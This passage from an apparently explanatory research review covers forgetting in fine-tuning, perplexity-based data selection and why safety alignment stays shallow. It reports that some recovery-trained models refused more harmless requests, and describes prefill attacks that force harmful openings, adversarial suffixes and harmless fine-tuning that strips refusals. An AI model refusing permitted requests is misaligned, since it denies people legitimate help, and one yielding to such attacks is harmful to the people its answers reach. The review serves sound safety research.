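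| Training answers | Mean perplexity | Size of weight change | Other tasks | MBPP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human solutions | 4.83 | 17.75 | −34.71% | −2.23% |
| Model's rephrasings of them | 1.69 | 7.31 | −5.32% | −9.58% |
| Model's own solutions | 1.16 | 6.53 | +3.09% | +1.55% |
| Human solutions, unlikely tokens masked | – | 0.55 | −0.16% | +3.20% |

The largest loss was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 72.6% to 18.5% after ordinary training on human solutions. With masking, it rose to 75.4% instead. Wu and colleagues give the masked model's average change on other tasks as −0.16% in one place and 1.90% in another, but by either figure it forgot almost nothing. Masking took 4.5 minutes of GPU time, compared with 16.8 hours for generating and checking the model's own solutions.

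Masking leaves less text to learn from, which could reduce forgetting whichever tokens it removes. Wu and colleagues tested this by masking a random quarter of the tokens in one run and the most likely quarter in another. Llama's performance on other tasks fell by an average of 40.41% with random masking and 33.01% when the most likely tokens were masked, so the choice of tokens mattered for this model. The result was less clear for Gemma 2 IT 2B, a smaller model from Google. Its performance fell by 38.2% with ordinary training, 8.6% with random masking, and 7.9% when the most likely tokens were masked. Masking the unlikely tokens still worked best, with a gain of 0.4%.

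A few very unlikely tokens may cause most of the forgetting. When Wu and colleagues masked only the tokens to which Gemma gave a probability below one in a thousand, about 6% of the total, its drop in performance on other tasks shrank from 38.2% to 2.9%. Gradient size only partly explains this, because a token with a probability of 0.001 pushes its own score up barely more than one with a probability of 0.1 does (0.999 compared with 0.9). The updates from very unlikely tokens may also conflict more with what the model has already learned.

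The protection also did not depend on the answers being right. Wu and colleagues trained Llama only on its own failed solutions to the Python problems. Its MBPP accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.1%, but it scored 77.0% on GSM8K, about the same as after training on correct solutions (77.3%). A developer therefore can't infer from good retention that the training data taught the right thing.

### Why the size of the weight change is a poor guide

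Smaller changes in the weights can't be the whole reason for the reduced forgetting, although Wu and colleagues attribute it to them. In their own results, rephrased answers changed Gemma's weights slightly more than human answers did (5.78 compared with 5.69), yet the average loss on other tasks was 3.23% with rephrased answers and 38.19% with human answers. In the table above, Llama's own solutions changed its weights about twelve times as much as masked human solutions did, and neither caused much forgetting.

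They also trained Llama on the full human solutions with various restraints, choosing some settings to give weight changes similar to those from masking.

| Method | Size of weight change | Other tasks | MBPP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropout 0.05, no weight decay | 0.75 | −9.24% | −9.82% |
| Dropout 0.3, weight decay 0.2 | 0.71 | −3.50% | −8.03% |
| Dropout 0.3, weight decay 0.5 | 0.54 | −11.15% | +2.86% |
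| Penalty on KL divergence | 0.00 | −0.24% | +2.24% |
| Selective token masking | 0.55 | +1.90% | +3.12% |

Among the three runs with dropout, the one with the smallest weight change forgot the most. Masking unlikely tokens led to less forgetting at a similar size of weight change, which suggests that these tokens change a model in more damaging directions. The KL penalty worked nearly as well as masking even though it left the unlikely tokens in the loss, so limiting how far the model's outputs moved was apparently enough to prevent most of the forgetting. The weight change with the KL penalty was too small to show at this precision, but it must have been above zero because the model improved at the task.

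### Movement in the model's outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues compared several possible predictors of forgetting in a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In the further training, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of the change in the weights explained 34–58%, and measures of the change in the network's internal activity explained 52–55%. In language models, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71%.

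The digit task has many perfect solutions. Shown a 4, a network can always answer 4, always answer 8 or divide its answers among all the even digits. Ordinary supervised training pulls the network towards whichever solution the labels contain. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so the network can stay close to its original behaviour. The earlier result about safe answers also holds for correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, the one obtained by discarding the model's wrong answers has the smallest KL divergence from the model.

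Supervised training can also limit forgetting, as long as its target is close to the original model. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that required the least KL divergence from the original model and trained on them, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in a larger set of experiments, which trained Llama and Qwen language models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Some results reversed the expected order. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, trained on its own answers to general knowledge questions, had a KL divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 percentage points on other tasks. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on arithmetic puzzles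 by reinforcement learning, had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing. KL divergence may predict forgetting better within one task than across tasks, since different tasks give such different ranges of values.

Chen and colleagues also found that training a model on its own answers can still cause forgetting. They sampled five answers per question from each model before training, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. After training on general knowledge questions this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 points when the answers came from a much larger Llama model. Regenerating the answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting in their experiments with Qwen models. The calculation above may explain this, because the pushes from a model's own text cancel only while the text matches the model, and a fixed set of answers matches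 it less and less as training continues.

### How one example interferes with another

Neither perplexity nor KL divergence on a new task explains why learning that task disturbs an old one. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, address this by asking how a training step on one token, $u$, changes the log-probability of another token, $v$, in a different context. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

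$$\Delta\log\pi(v)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(v)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(u)=\eta\,a_v^{\top}K_{vu}\,a_u.$$

Here $a_u$ is the target minus the predicted probabilities for $u$, which is how much training on $u$ pushes each score up or down, and $a_v$ is the same for $v$. The matrix $K_{vu}$ measures how much the two sets of scores depend on the same weights in the same way. When the training token is likely, $a_u$ is small, which limits the interference. But interference also depends on $K_{vu}$, which perplexity doesn't measure.

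Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves the result unchanged, so training on $u$ affects $v$ as much as training on $v$ would affect $u$. Zhang and colleagues use this symmetry to argue that likely text is compatible with earlier knowledge. If a model finds a text likely without having trained on it, its earlier training must have raised that text's probability. By symmetry, training on the text should then support the earlier knowledge. This is plausible on average but doesn't follow for every ability, since a text may be likely because of one part of the earlier training and still conflict with another. The equation also describes a single small training step, and extending it to a whole training run assumes that $K_{vu}$ stays roughly constant.

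To test the idea on a task that was new to the models, Zhang and colleagues cut photographs into nine shuffled tiles and asked Qwen2.5-VL models, which accept images as well as text, for the correct order. Neither GPT-4o nor the Qwen models could solve the puzzles before training. More than 27,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 75% accuracy. The researchers then had the trained model write out solutions with its reasoning, and kept the correct ones. They used these for supervised training of the original model, and compared the results with training on answers alone and on reasoning written by GPT-4o. They measured forgetting on several older tasks, including locating a described object in a picture.

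| Training of the 7B model | Puzzles solved | Objects located |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 90.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75% | 89.4% |
| Supervised, bare answers | 80% | 32.9% |
| Supervised, GPT-4o's reasoning | 78% | 52.5% |
| Supervised, reasoning from the trained model | 81% | 81.4% |

The trained model's reasoning had a lower perplexity under the original model than GPT-4o's reasoning did, and training on it caused much less forgetting. All three supervised runs used the same type of loss, so the difference came from the data. Text-only mathematics showed a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.1% on GSM8K before training on new problems. Afterwards it scored 90.3% if trained with reasoning from the reinforcement-trained model, 85.8% with GPT-4o's reasoning and 21.8% with answers alone.

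Zhang and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the size of $K_{vu}$ and found that bare answers interfered far more with object location than reasoning did. But the measure did not fully explain forgetting. In the 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o's reasoning had smaller values than the trained model's reasoning but caused more forgetting. They attributed this to the higher perplexity of GPT-4o's reasoning.

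Zhang and colleagues also stopped reinforcement learning early, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and attached the correct answers to the reasoning it wrote. Training on this text taught the puzzles about as well as training on reasoning from a model that had mastered them, and it caused similarly little forgetting. Most of each training example was familiar, and the new information was in a few tokens at the end.

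### How much careful tuning achieves

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that researchers often choose training settings for the best score on the new task and then blame the method for the forgetting that follows. This challenges the assumption behind most of these comparisons that ordinary supervised training causes a lot of forgetting.

They repeated one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which Llama 3.1 8B trains on general knowledge questions with answers from a larger model. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 128 examples per step, the model gained 9.34 points on the new task and lost 33.00 on other tasks. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 16 examples per step, it gained 12.13 points on the new task and 0.55 on the others. With reinforcement learning, it gained 11.95 points on the new task and lost 1.22 on the others.

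Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training models on their own answers. It reduced forgetting but prevented the models from reaching the same score. Joshi and colleagues reduced the batch size as well, so their model took eight times as many steps in each pass through the data. This may be why it could learn the task with smaller steps.

Wu and colleagues' results also support this. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, ordinary training on Python problems lowered Llama's performance on other tasks by 34.7%. At 10⁻⁷, the drop was only 1.6%, and MBPP accuracy rose by 1.33%. Masking still did slightly better at the lower rate, improving performance on other tasks by 1.39% and on MBPP by 2.23%. But most of masking's advantage at the higher rate came from how badly ordinary training did there.

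Joshi and colleagues then compared ordinary supervised training with on-policy self-distillation. In their version, the model writes an answer and learns to match target probabilities for each token, which come from a copy of the model that has seen a worked example. They tuned both methods to maximize the sum of the gain on the new task and the change on nine older abilities. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

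| New task | Ordinary training: gain | Loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Choosing software tools | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods performed about equally on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam self-distillation gained more and forgot less. When losses on older abilities were limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained up to 18.5 points on the bar exam, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates. This matters to a developer who can't test every ability worth keeping. However, self-distillation took about 1.9 times as much computing for training.

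Joshi and colleagues did not test low-perplexity selection, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. The results suggest that likely data help most when the learning rate is high or when the new task is hard to learn without disturbing old abilities. A fair test of low-perplexity selection for safety training would tune the learning rate separately for the selected and the full data. Otherwise, researchers could credit selection for a smaller safety tax that a lower learning rate would also have achieved.

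### The same protection for safe and unsafe behaviour

The gradient argument applies to both good and bad behaviour, so likely data preserve whatever the model did before. Their effect on safety therefore depends on when a developer uses them. After safety training, they help to preserve refusals, but during safety training they can preserve the model's willingness to answer harmful requests.

Two studies found the first effect. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B-Chat rewrite the answers in a training set in its own words, using the originals as a guide, and then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. For Dolly, a general set of instructions with human-written answers, training on the original answers raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.19% to 18.27%, while training on the rewritten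 answers raised it to only 3.65%. When the harmful requests included a suffix designed to defeat refusals, the ASR was 11.15% before fine-tuning, 73.46% after training on the original answers and 27.31% after training on the rewritten ones.

The protection was weaker for school mathematics, where the attack success rate (ASR) without a suffix was 17.88% after fine-tuning on the original answers and 12.88% after fine-tuning on the rewritten ones. Yang and colleagues identified safe answers by matching keywords, which can count a refusal in unusual words as unsafe or an answer that apologizes and then complies as safe.

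In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) instead used a classifier trained on human judgements. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the Dolly questions and on Alpaca, another general set, with either the original answers or answers the model had written without seeing the originals. Training on its own answers left the model far less harmful than training on the originals. One pass over its own Dolly answers made it slightly safer than before, though after more passes its safety fell a little below the starting level. Since the fine-tuning procedure was the same for both kinds of answers, the content of the original answers must have caused most of the damage from training on them.

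Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds, and the results sometimes varied widely. After four passes over the original Dolly answers, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one kind of data protects safety better.

The safety test of selective token masking has a different problem, because ordinary training didn't reduce refusals and so left masking nothing to prevent. Wu and colleagues found that Gemma refused 98.46% of harmful requests before training on Python problems, 98.84% after ordinary training and 98.65% after training with masking. After ordinary training, the model also lost only 1.7% on other tasks, compared with 38.19% in the main experiment, so the training was probably much gentler. The test doesn't show whether masking would protect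 safety in training that causes serious forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues included two safety benchmarks among their nine tests of older abilities, and self-distillation had no consistent advantage on them. After bar exam training, the score on a test of whether the model recognises and refuses harmful prompts fell from 77.2% to 65.2% with ordinary training and to 70.9% with self-distillation. After chemistry training, the score was 75.1% with ordinary training and 73.0% with self-distillation. On the second benchmark, which tests whether the model resists attempts to get round its refusals, chemistry training lowered the score from 21.5% to 18.0% with ordinary training and to 13.4% with self-distillation. A method can therefore preserve a model's abilities on average and still weaken its safety.

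In all these studies, the training data taught mathematics, programming, general instructions or similar tasks, and safety was at most something to preserve. Safety training has to change part of the model's earlier behaviour. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which starts its reply to a harmful request with "I" only one time in ten, is trained on the answer "I cannot help." The perplexity of "I" is 10, so selective token masking with the threshold of 2.5 removes it from the loss. If the model assigns high probability to the rest of the refusal after "I", those tokens stay in the loss. The model is then trained to continue a refusal but not directly trained to start one.

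A developer could train on the unlikely opening of a refusal and mask only unusual wording later in it. This would reduce unnecessary change to the model but not the minimum change that safety requires, which is largest on prompts the model usually answers unsafely. If KL divergence predicts forgetting in safety training as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, training on those prompts is also the most likely to damage the model's other abilities.

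## Whether safety reaches past the first words of an answer

Ordinary safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. If an answer already begins with harmful text, a model that normally refuses will often continue it. Developers can counter this by training on recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. A model probably finds such text unlikely, so selecting training data for low perplexity would tend to remove it. Even when safety training reaches further into the answer, a short run of harmless fine-tuning can undo it.

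### Where safety training changes the model

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the unaligned base models behind them, one token at a time. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards write a harmful answer to each of their 330 test requests. They then gave both models the same answer up to position $k$ and computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\right),$$

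which measures how differently the two models would continue the same harmful text. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

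Changing the first few tokens is enough to make a model look safe. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The unaligned base model answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully, but that rate fell to 16.4% when they forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start to refuse usually go on refusing, so safety training has little to add beyond the opening.

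To test the opposite case, Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat on the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. They also trained other versions of the model on recovery examples, using 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example was a plain refusal. Otherwise, the refusal came after the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, with $k$ drawn at random up to a maximum. The loss covered only the refusal. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for different maximum values of $k$.

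| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 tokens forced | 20 forced | 40 forced | 160 forced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

With no forced opening, all four models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, so testing them on ordinary requests would not have shown any difference between them. Safety extended somewhat beyond the opening lengths used in training, but weakened as the openings got longer. The version trained on openings of up to 100 tokens also had a higher KL divergence from the base model at later positions. KL divergence measures how much a model changed, not whether it improved, so the fall in ASR is the stronger evidence.

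Recovery training also helped when the attack didn't force the first words of the answer. A model that samples its words at random sometimes fails to refuse a request it would usually refuse, and trying many sampling settings makes this more likely. Taking the most harmful answer across many settings gave an attack success rate of 54.9% for the original model and 11.3% for the recovery-trained one.

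Recovery training only slightly reduced the model's other abilities. Accuracy on school mathematics went from 25.5% to 25.2%, and the win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. To preserve the model's other behaviour, Qi and colleagues had mixed in ordinary instructions with answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat itself. Recovery training also mainly changes what the model does after a harmful opening, which rarely occurs in a harmless conversation. It may still make some models too cautious. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that a recovery-trained Llama-2 refused more harmless requests, although Gemma-2-9B did not.

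Newer models have the same weakness. In tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a forced opening of 100 tokens. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that forced openings still reliably produce harmful answers from the latest open-weight models.

### Why the training signal is strongest at the start

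Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write safety examples have no reason to write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on answers it writes itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training doesn't penalize its willingness to continue one.

Bach and colleagues instead point to how models learn from sequences. Early tokens are part of the context for every later token, so the weights that shape them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes only to its own term, and the long context before it dilutes its signal. On this account, training ends before it has changed the later positions much, so the base model's preferences remain there.

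To find the base model's remaining preferences, Bach and colleagues looked for tokens to which it gave a higher probability than the aligned model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens. Penalising such tokens as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answers cut the attack success rate after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. These preferences therefore matter for safety, but this doesn't establish why they remained. Distance from the start of the answer doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since recovery training needed only 256 requests to teach refusals that can begin as late as the hundredth token.

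Likelihood offers a better explanation. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of a model to continue in whatever direction the text has already taken. Suppose that, after the first few tokens of a refusal, the base model gives each next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. The matrix of derivatives of its probabilities $\pi$ with respect to its scores $z$ then satisfies

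$$\left\|\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z}\right\|_F<\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where the norm on the left is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When $\varepsilon$ is small, late tokens produce only small gradients. Lyu and colleagues prove that supervised or preference training then leaves the later positions close to the base model, provided that the steps are small enough.

Real refusals fit this assumption only loosely. When Lyu and colleagues scored 256 refusals with the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5. The bound is 0.2 at a probability of 0.98, but at 0.5 it is 1, which adds no information because the norm can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case. Still, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, and likelier tokens change the model less in training, so the general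 tendency holds.

Training on refusals the model finds unlikely probably wouldn't make its safety deeper. The later tokens of these refusals produce larger gradients, but they come after a refusal has already begun. Unusual wording there would teach the model to refuse in a different style, and probably not to stop once it had started to comply.

An experiment by Lyu and colleagues supports this reading. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain refusals in one run, and in another on the same refusals placed after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. After a forced opening of 25 tokens, the attack success rate was 75.3% for the first model and 3.8% for the second. After 100 tokens, it was 84.3% and 20.9%. Since the refusals were identical, the difference came from the text before them. The refusals, taken from the data of Qi and colleagues, were the model's own, so the plain set probably had a high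 likelihood under this model, and training on it left the model's safety shallow. But without a third run on unlikely plain refusals, the experiment can't show that high likelihood caused the shallowness.

Even recovery training protects a model only in the situations its examples cover. When 25 tokens of harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, the recovery-trained model went on to produce harmful text in 18.4% of cases. Training on such interruptions lowered the figure to 2.7%.

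### A refusal of 40 tokens

A single number for the whole answer can hide the token that matters most. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens, and the reference model gives the first a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.98. The perplexity is

$$\exp\left(\frac{-\log 0.3-39\log 0.98}{40}\right)=\exp\left(\frac{1.204+0.788}{40}\right)\approx 1.05.$$

If the first token's probability is 0.01, the perplexity is still about 1.14. The model is thirty times less likely to start this refusal, yet the two scores are almost the same. A filter on whole answers would keep both examples unless its threshold were extremely strict. In the harder case, training would push up the first token in proportion to 0.99 and each later token in proportion to 0.02. The model would get the correction it needs at the start and very little afterwards, so its safety would probably be shallow.

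At Wu and colleagues' probability threshold of 0.4, selective token masking removes the first token in both versions of the example and keeps the other 39, which only teach the model to finish a refusal. The mask keeps the first token of a refusal on prompts where its probability is already above 0.4, so masked safety training would strengthen refusals mainly where the model was already inclined to refuse.

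A filter may discard a valuable refusal because the rest of its wording is odd, but any answer it keeps still includes the decisive token. A mask can remove that token even from an ordinary refusal, and it does so on the prompts where training on it matters most.

With more realistic probabilities, the first token would still make little difference to the score. If each later token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexities would be 2.03 and 2.21. A mask would also remove some of the later tokens, because an average of 0.5 includes many below 0.4. The figure of 0.5 comes from the probabilities base models give to a chat model's refusals, and a model would probably give its own refusals higher probabilities.

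Exempting the opening of a refusal from the mask would not always solve this, because the decision does not always come first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess each request before it replies. The model diverges from its unaligned version throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token that states the decision and less after that. For a model like this, the exemption would have to cover the decision wherever it appears.

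### Would selection discard recovery examples?

Qi and colleagues describe their recovery examples as incoherent text that neither a human nor a model would be likely to write. Selecting data the model already finds likely may well discard these examples, because the refusal begins in the middle of a harmful answer, where the next word of that answer is more probable. This is an inference, since they do not report the examples' perplexity. *Self-ReSET* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning models, reporting that recovery texts written in advance differ substantially from the reasoning the models produce themselves.

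Whether a filter removes these examples depends on how it works and, for some filters, on the refusal's length. Suppose the first token of the refusal has a probability of 0.0001 after the harmful opening, and the other 39 again have 0.98. The refusal's perplexity is then 1.28, so a fixed threshold of 2.5 would keep it. A developer who ranked the examples and kept the likeliest half would tend to drop it, because plain refusals of the same length have perplexities of 1.05 or 1.14. If the refusal had only five tokens, its perplexity would be 6.4, and the fixed threshold would remove it too. A token mask would remove the unlikely first token, where the answer turns to refusal, at either length.

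Developers can avoid some of this conflict by letting the model write the recovery. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) trains a model by starting it on unsafe reasoning from another model, letting it continue, and rewarding it if the final answer is safe. For supervised training, a developer could sample many of the model's continuations of harmful openings and train on the safe ones.

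Training on the model's own safe continuations would reduce the change due to unfamiliar wording, but the model must still change by at least $-\log P(\text{safe})$ nats, whether it is answering a prompt or continuing a half-written answer. After a 40-token opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.0%, so its P(safe) was at most 0.43 and the minimum change is at least 0.84 nats. In tests by Bach and colleagues, forced openings had an ASR of 96.1% on Qwen-3-8B, which puts the minimum at about 3.2 nats. Few of that model's own continuations would be safe enough to keep.

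### Does deeper safety last longer?

If shallow safety were the main reason that later fine-tuning undoes refusals, recovery training should make refusals more durable. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original and the recovery-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless tasks, and on examples that teach the model to present itself as completely obedient. They repeated each run with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows the ASR on ordinary harmful requests after fine-tuning.

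| Later fine-tuning | Original | Original, warm-up | Recovery-trained | Recovery-trained, warm-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Complete obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 53.9% | 37.0% |

Recovery training helped in every row, but on the harmless tasks much of its apparent benefit disappears once the original model also gets a warm-up. For dialogue summaries, the gap between the two models shrinks from 21.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

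Bach and colleagues also found a link between depth and durability. Their method for deepening safety trains the model to give less weight to tokens that the base model favours. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the general set of instructions, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 21.4% of harmful requests, compared with 4.4% for both a version deepened by their method and one trained on recovery examples. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their method reduced failures less, from 24.7% to 13.8%. It had also left that model's safety shallower than Llama-2's. Forced openings still succeeded 44.3% of the time on Qwen, compared with 0.5% on Llama-2.

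*Any-Depth Alignment* gives contrary evidence. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca's harmless instructions. Fifty training steps cut the model's refusal rate after a forced opening of 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

These results are compatible because they come from different tests. Qi and colleagues and Bach and colleagues tested ordinary requests after the later fine-tuning, while Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested forced openings. Recovery training may help a model keep its usual refusals even though its ability to stop partway through a harmful answer disappears quickly. A developer who wants both needs to repeat the forced-opening test after the later fine-tuning.

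Information about harm survived the same fine-tuning much better, even without recovery training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also fine-tuned the ordinary chat version of Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca. They then interrupted its answers, inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, and applied a linear classifier to the model's internal activity at one of those tokens. Even after 1,000 steps of this harmless fine-tuning, the classifier flagged more than 99% of harmful answers interrupted after 100 tokens. They interpret this as evidence that the model keeps an internal representation of safety even when it stops behaving safely.

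A model can recognise harm without refusing, and the signal may owe little to safety training. The classifier was also nearly perfect on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse, even when the same inserted tokens gave it another chance. The classifier was not reliable against every threat, either. With it in place, the ASR for one type of adversarial prompt rose from a few per cent to 44% on Gemma after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, although it stayed at 4% on Llama-2.

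*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives another argument that safety training survives harmless fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, two differently aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had attack success rates of 85.70% and 59.60%. Forcing them to begin with a refusal cut these rates to 34.85% and 2.12%. But a forced refusal also cut the rate for the unaligned Llama-2 base model from 68.6% to 16.4%, so the test can't show whether the drop comes from surviving safety training or from a general tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%, which suggests that the harmless fine-tuning had mainly removed the model's tendency to start a refusal.

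## Safety training on the model's own answers

A model that complies with harmful requests will often refuse them when instructed to. Several methods use this to train for safety without an outside teacher. The model writes or scores answers with the instruction in place, then learns to behave the same way without it. These methods greatly reduce harmful answers with little loss of the model's other abilities, and some also make attacks that force the opening of an answer less effective. On harmful prompts, however, they often teach behaviour that the model was unlikely to produce without the instruction, so they don't simply train on likely data.

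### ThinkSafe

Lee and colleagues designed ThinkSafe for reasoning models. A developer puts an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A copy of the model with fixed weights then writes one answer to each of these prompts, including its chain of thought. It also answers harmless prompts without the instruction. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, labels every answer as safe or unsafe, and the developer discards the unsafe ones. The developer then removes the instruction and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts and answers with the ordinary supervised loss, so that it learns to refuse harmful prompts without the instruction.

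Lee and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 35.05% to 9.14%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 76.08% to 78.42%.

The instruction was essential. In a comparison run, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt without the instruction and kept the prompt only if the classifier accepted all five. They scored each model by averaging its rate of harmful answers and its rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better. The score was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on the uninstructed answers and 4.5% after ThinkSafe. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the five-sample filter keeps that prompt with probability $\alpha^5$. In the earlier example, it would keep 59% of the easy prompts and about three in ten million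 of the hard ones. So the model trained on its own answers, but mostly on answers to requests it already handled safely.

Self-written answers also have to resemble the model's usual output. When Lee and colleagues removed the chain of thought from the refusals but left it in the harmless answers, Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 77.2% when they kept it in both.

### Likely with the instruction, unlikely without it

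ThinkSafe's answers had a perplexity of 1.55 under the original Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples written with a larger model. But as with the 40-token refusal earlier, perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can be low even if the token that decides between refusing and complying is unlikely. In a 300-token answer, a single token with a probability of 0.001 would raise the perplexity only from 1.52 to 1.55.

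The instruction changes the probabilities in two ways. It makes safe answers more common, which is its purpose, and it also changes which safe answers the model prefers. For an answer $y$ to a harmful prompt $x$, let

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $I$ is the instruction and $\pi_0$ is the original model. If $w$ is the same for every safe answer, the instruction leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and the filtered answers match the KL-optimal target. Otherwise there is an extra cost. Lee and colleagues prove that

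$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_I^+\,\|\,\pi_0^+)\le\log(1+V),$$

where $\pi_I^+$ and $\pi_0^+$ are the distributions of safe answers with and without the instruction, and $V$ is the variance of $w$ over the uninstructed safe answers, divided by the square of its mean.

Suppose a model answers some harmful prompt safely 5% of the time. Four in five of these safe answers explain the danger and offer a harmless alternative, and the rest are curt refusals. With the instruction, the model is nearly always safe, but nine in ten of its safe answers are curt refusals. If the instruction changes nothing else about the safe answers, learning to answer this way without it takes 4.14 nats. Becoming safe takes at least 3.00 nats, and the change in style adds 1.15. The bound in this case is 1.40.

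ThinkSafe is therefore weaker evidence for low-perplexity selection than its average perplexity suggests. It gets safe answers to prompts that the model would rarely answer safely without instruction, so learning to give those answers uninstructed still requires a large change in behaviour.

### OPSA

ThinkSafe collects its answers once, before training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that imitating a fixed set of answers is itself a source of the safety tax. Their alternative, OPSA, is a form of on-policy self-distillation. The student answers each prompt without an instruction. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the same prompt with an instruction in front, and training pulls the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

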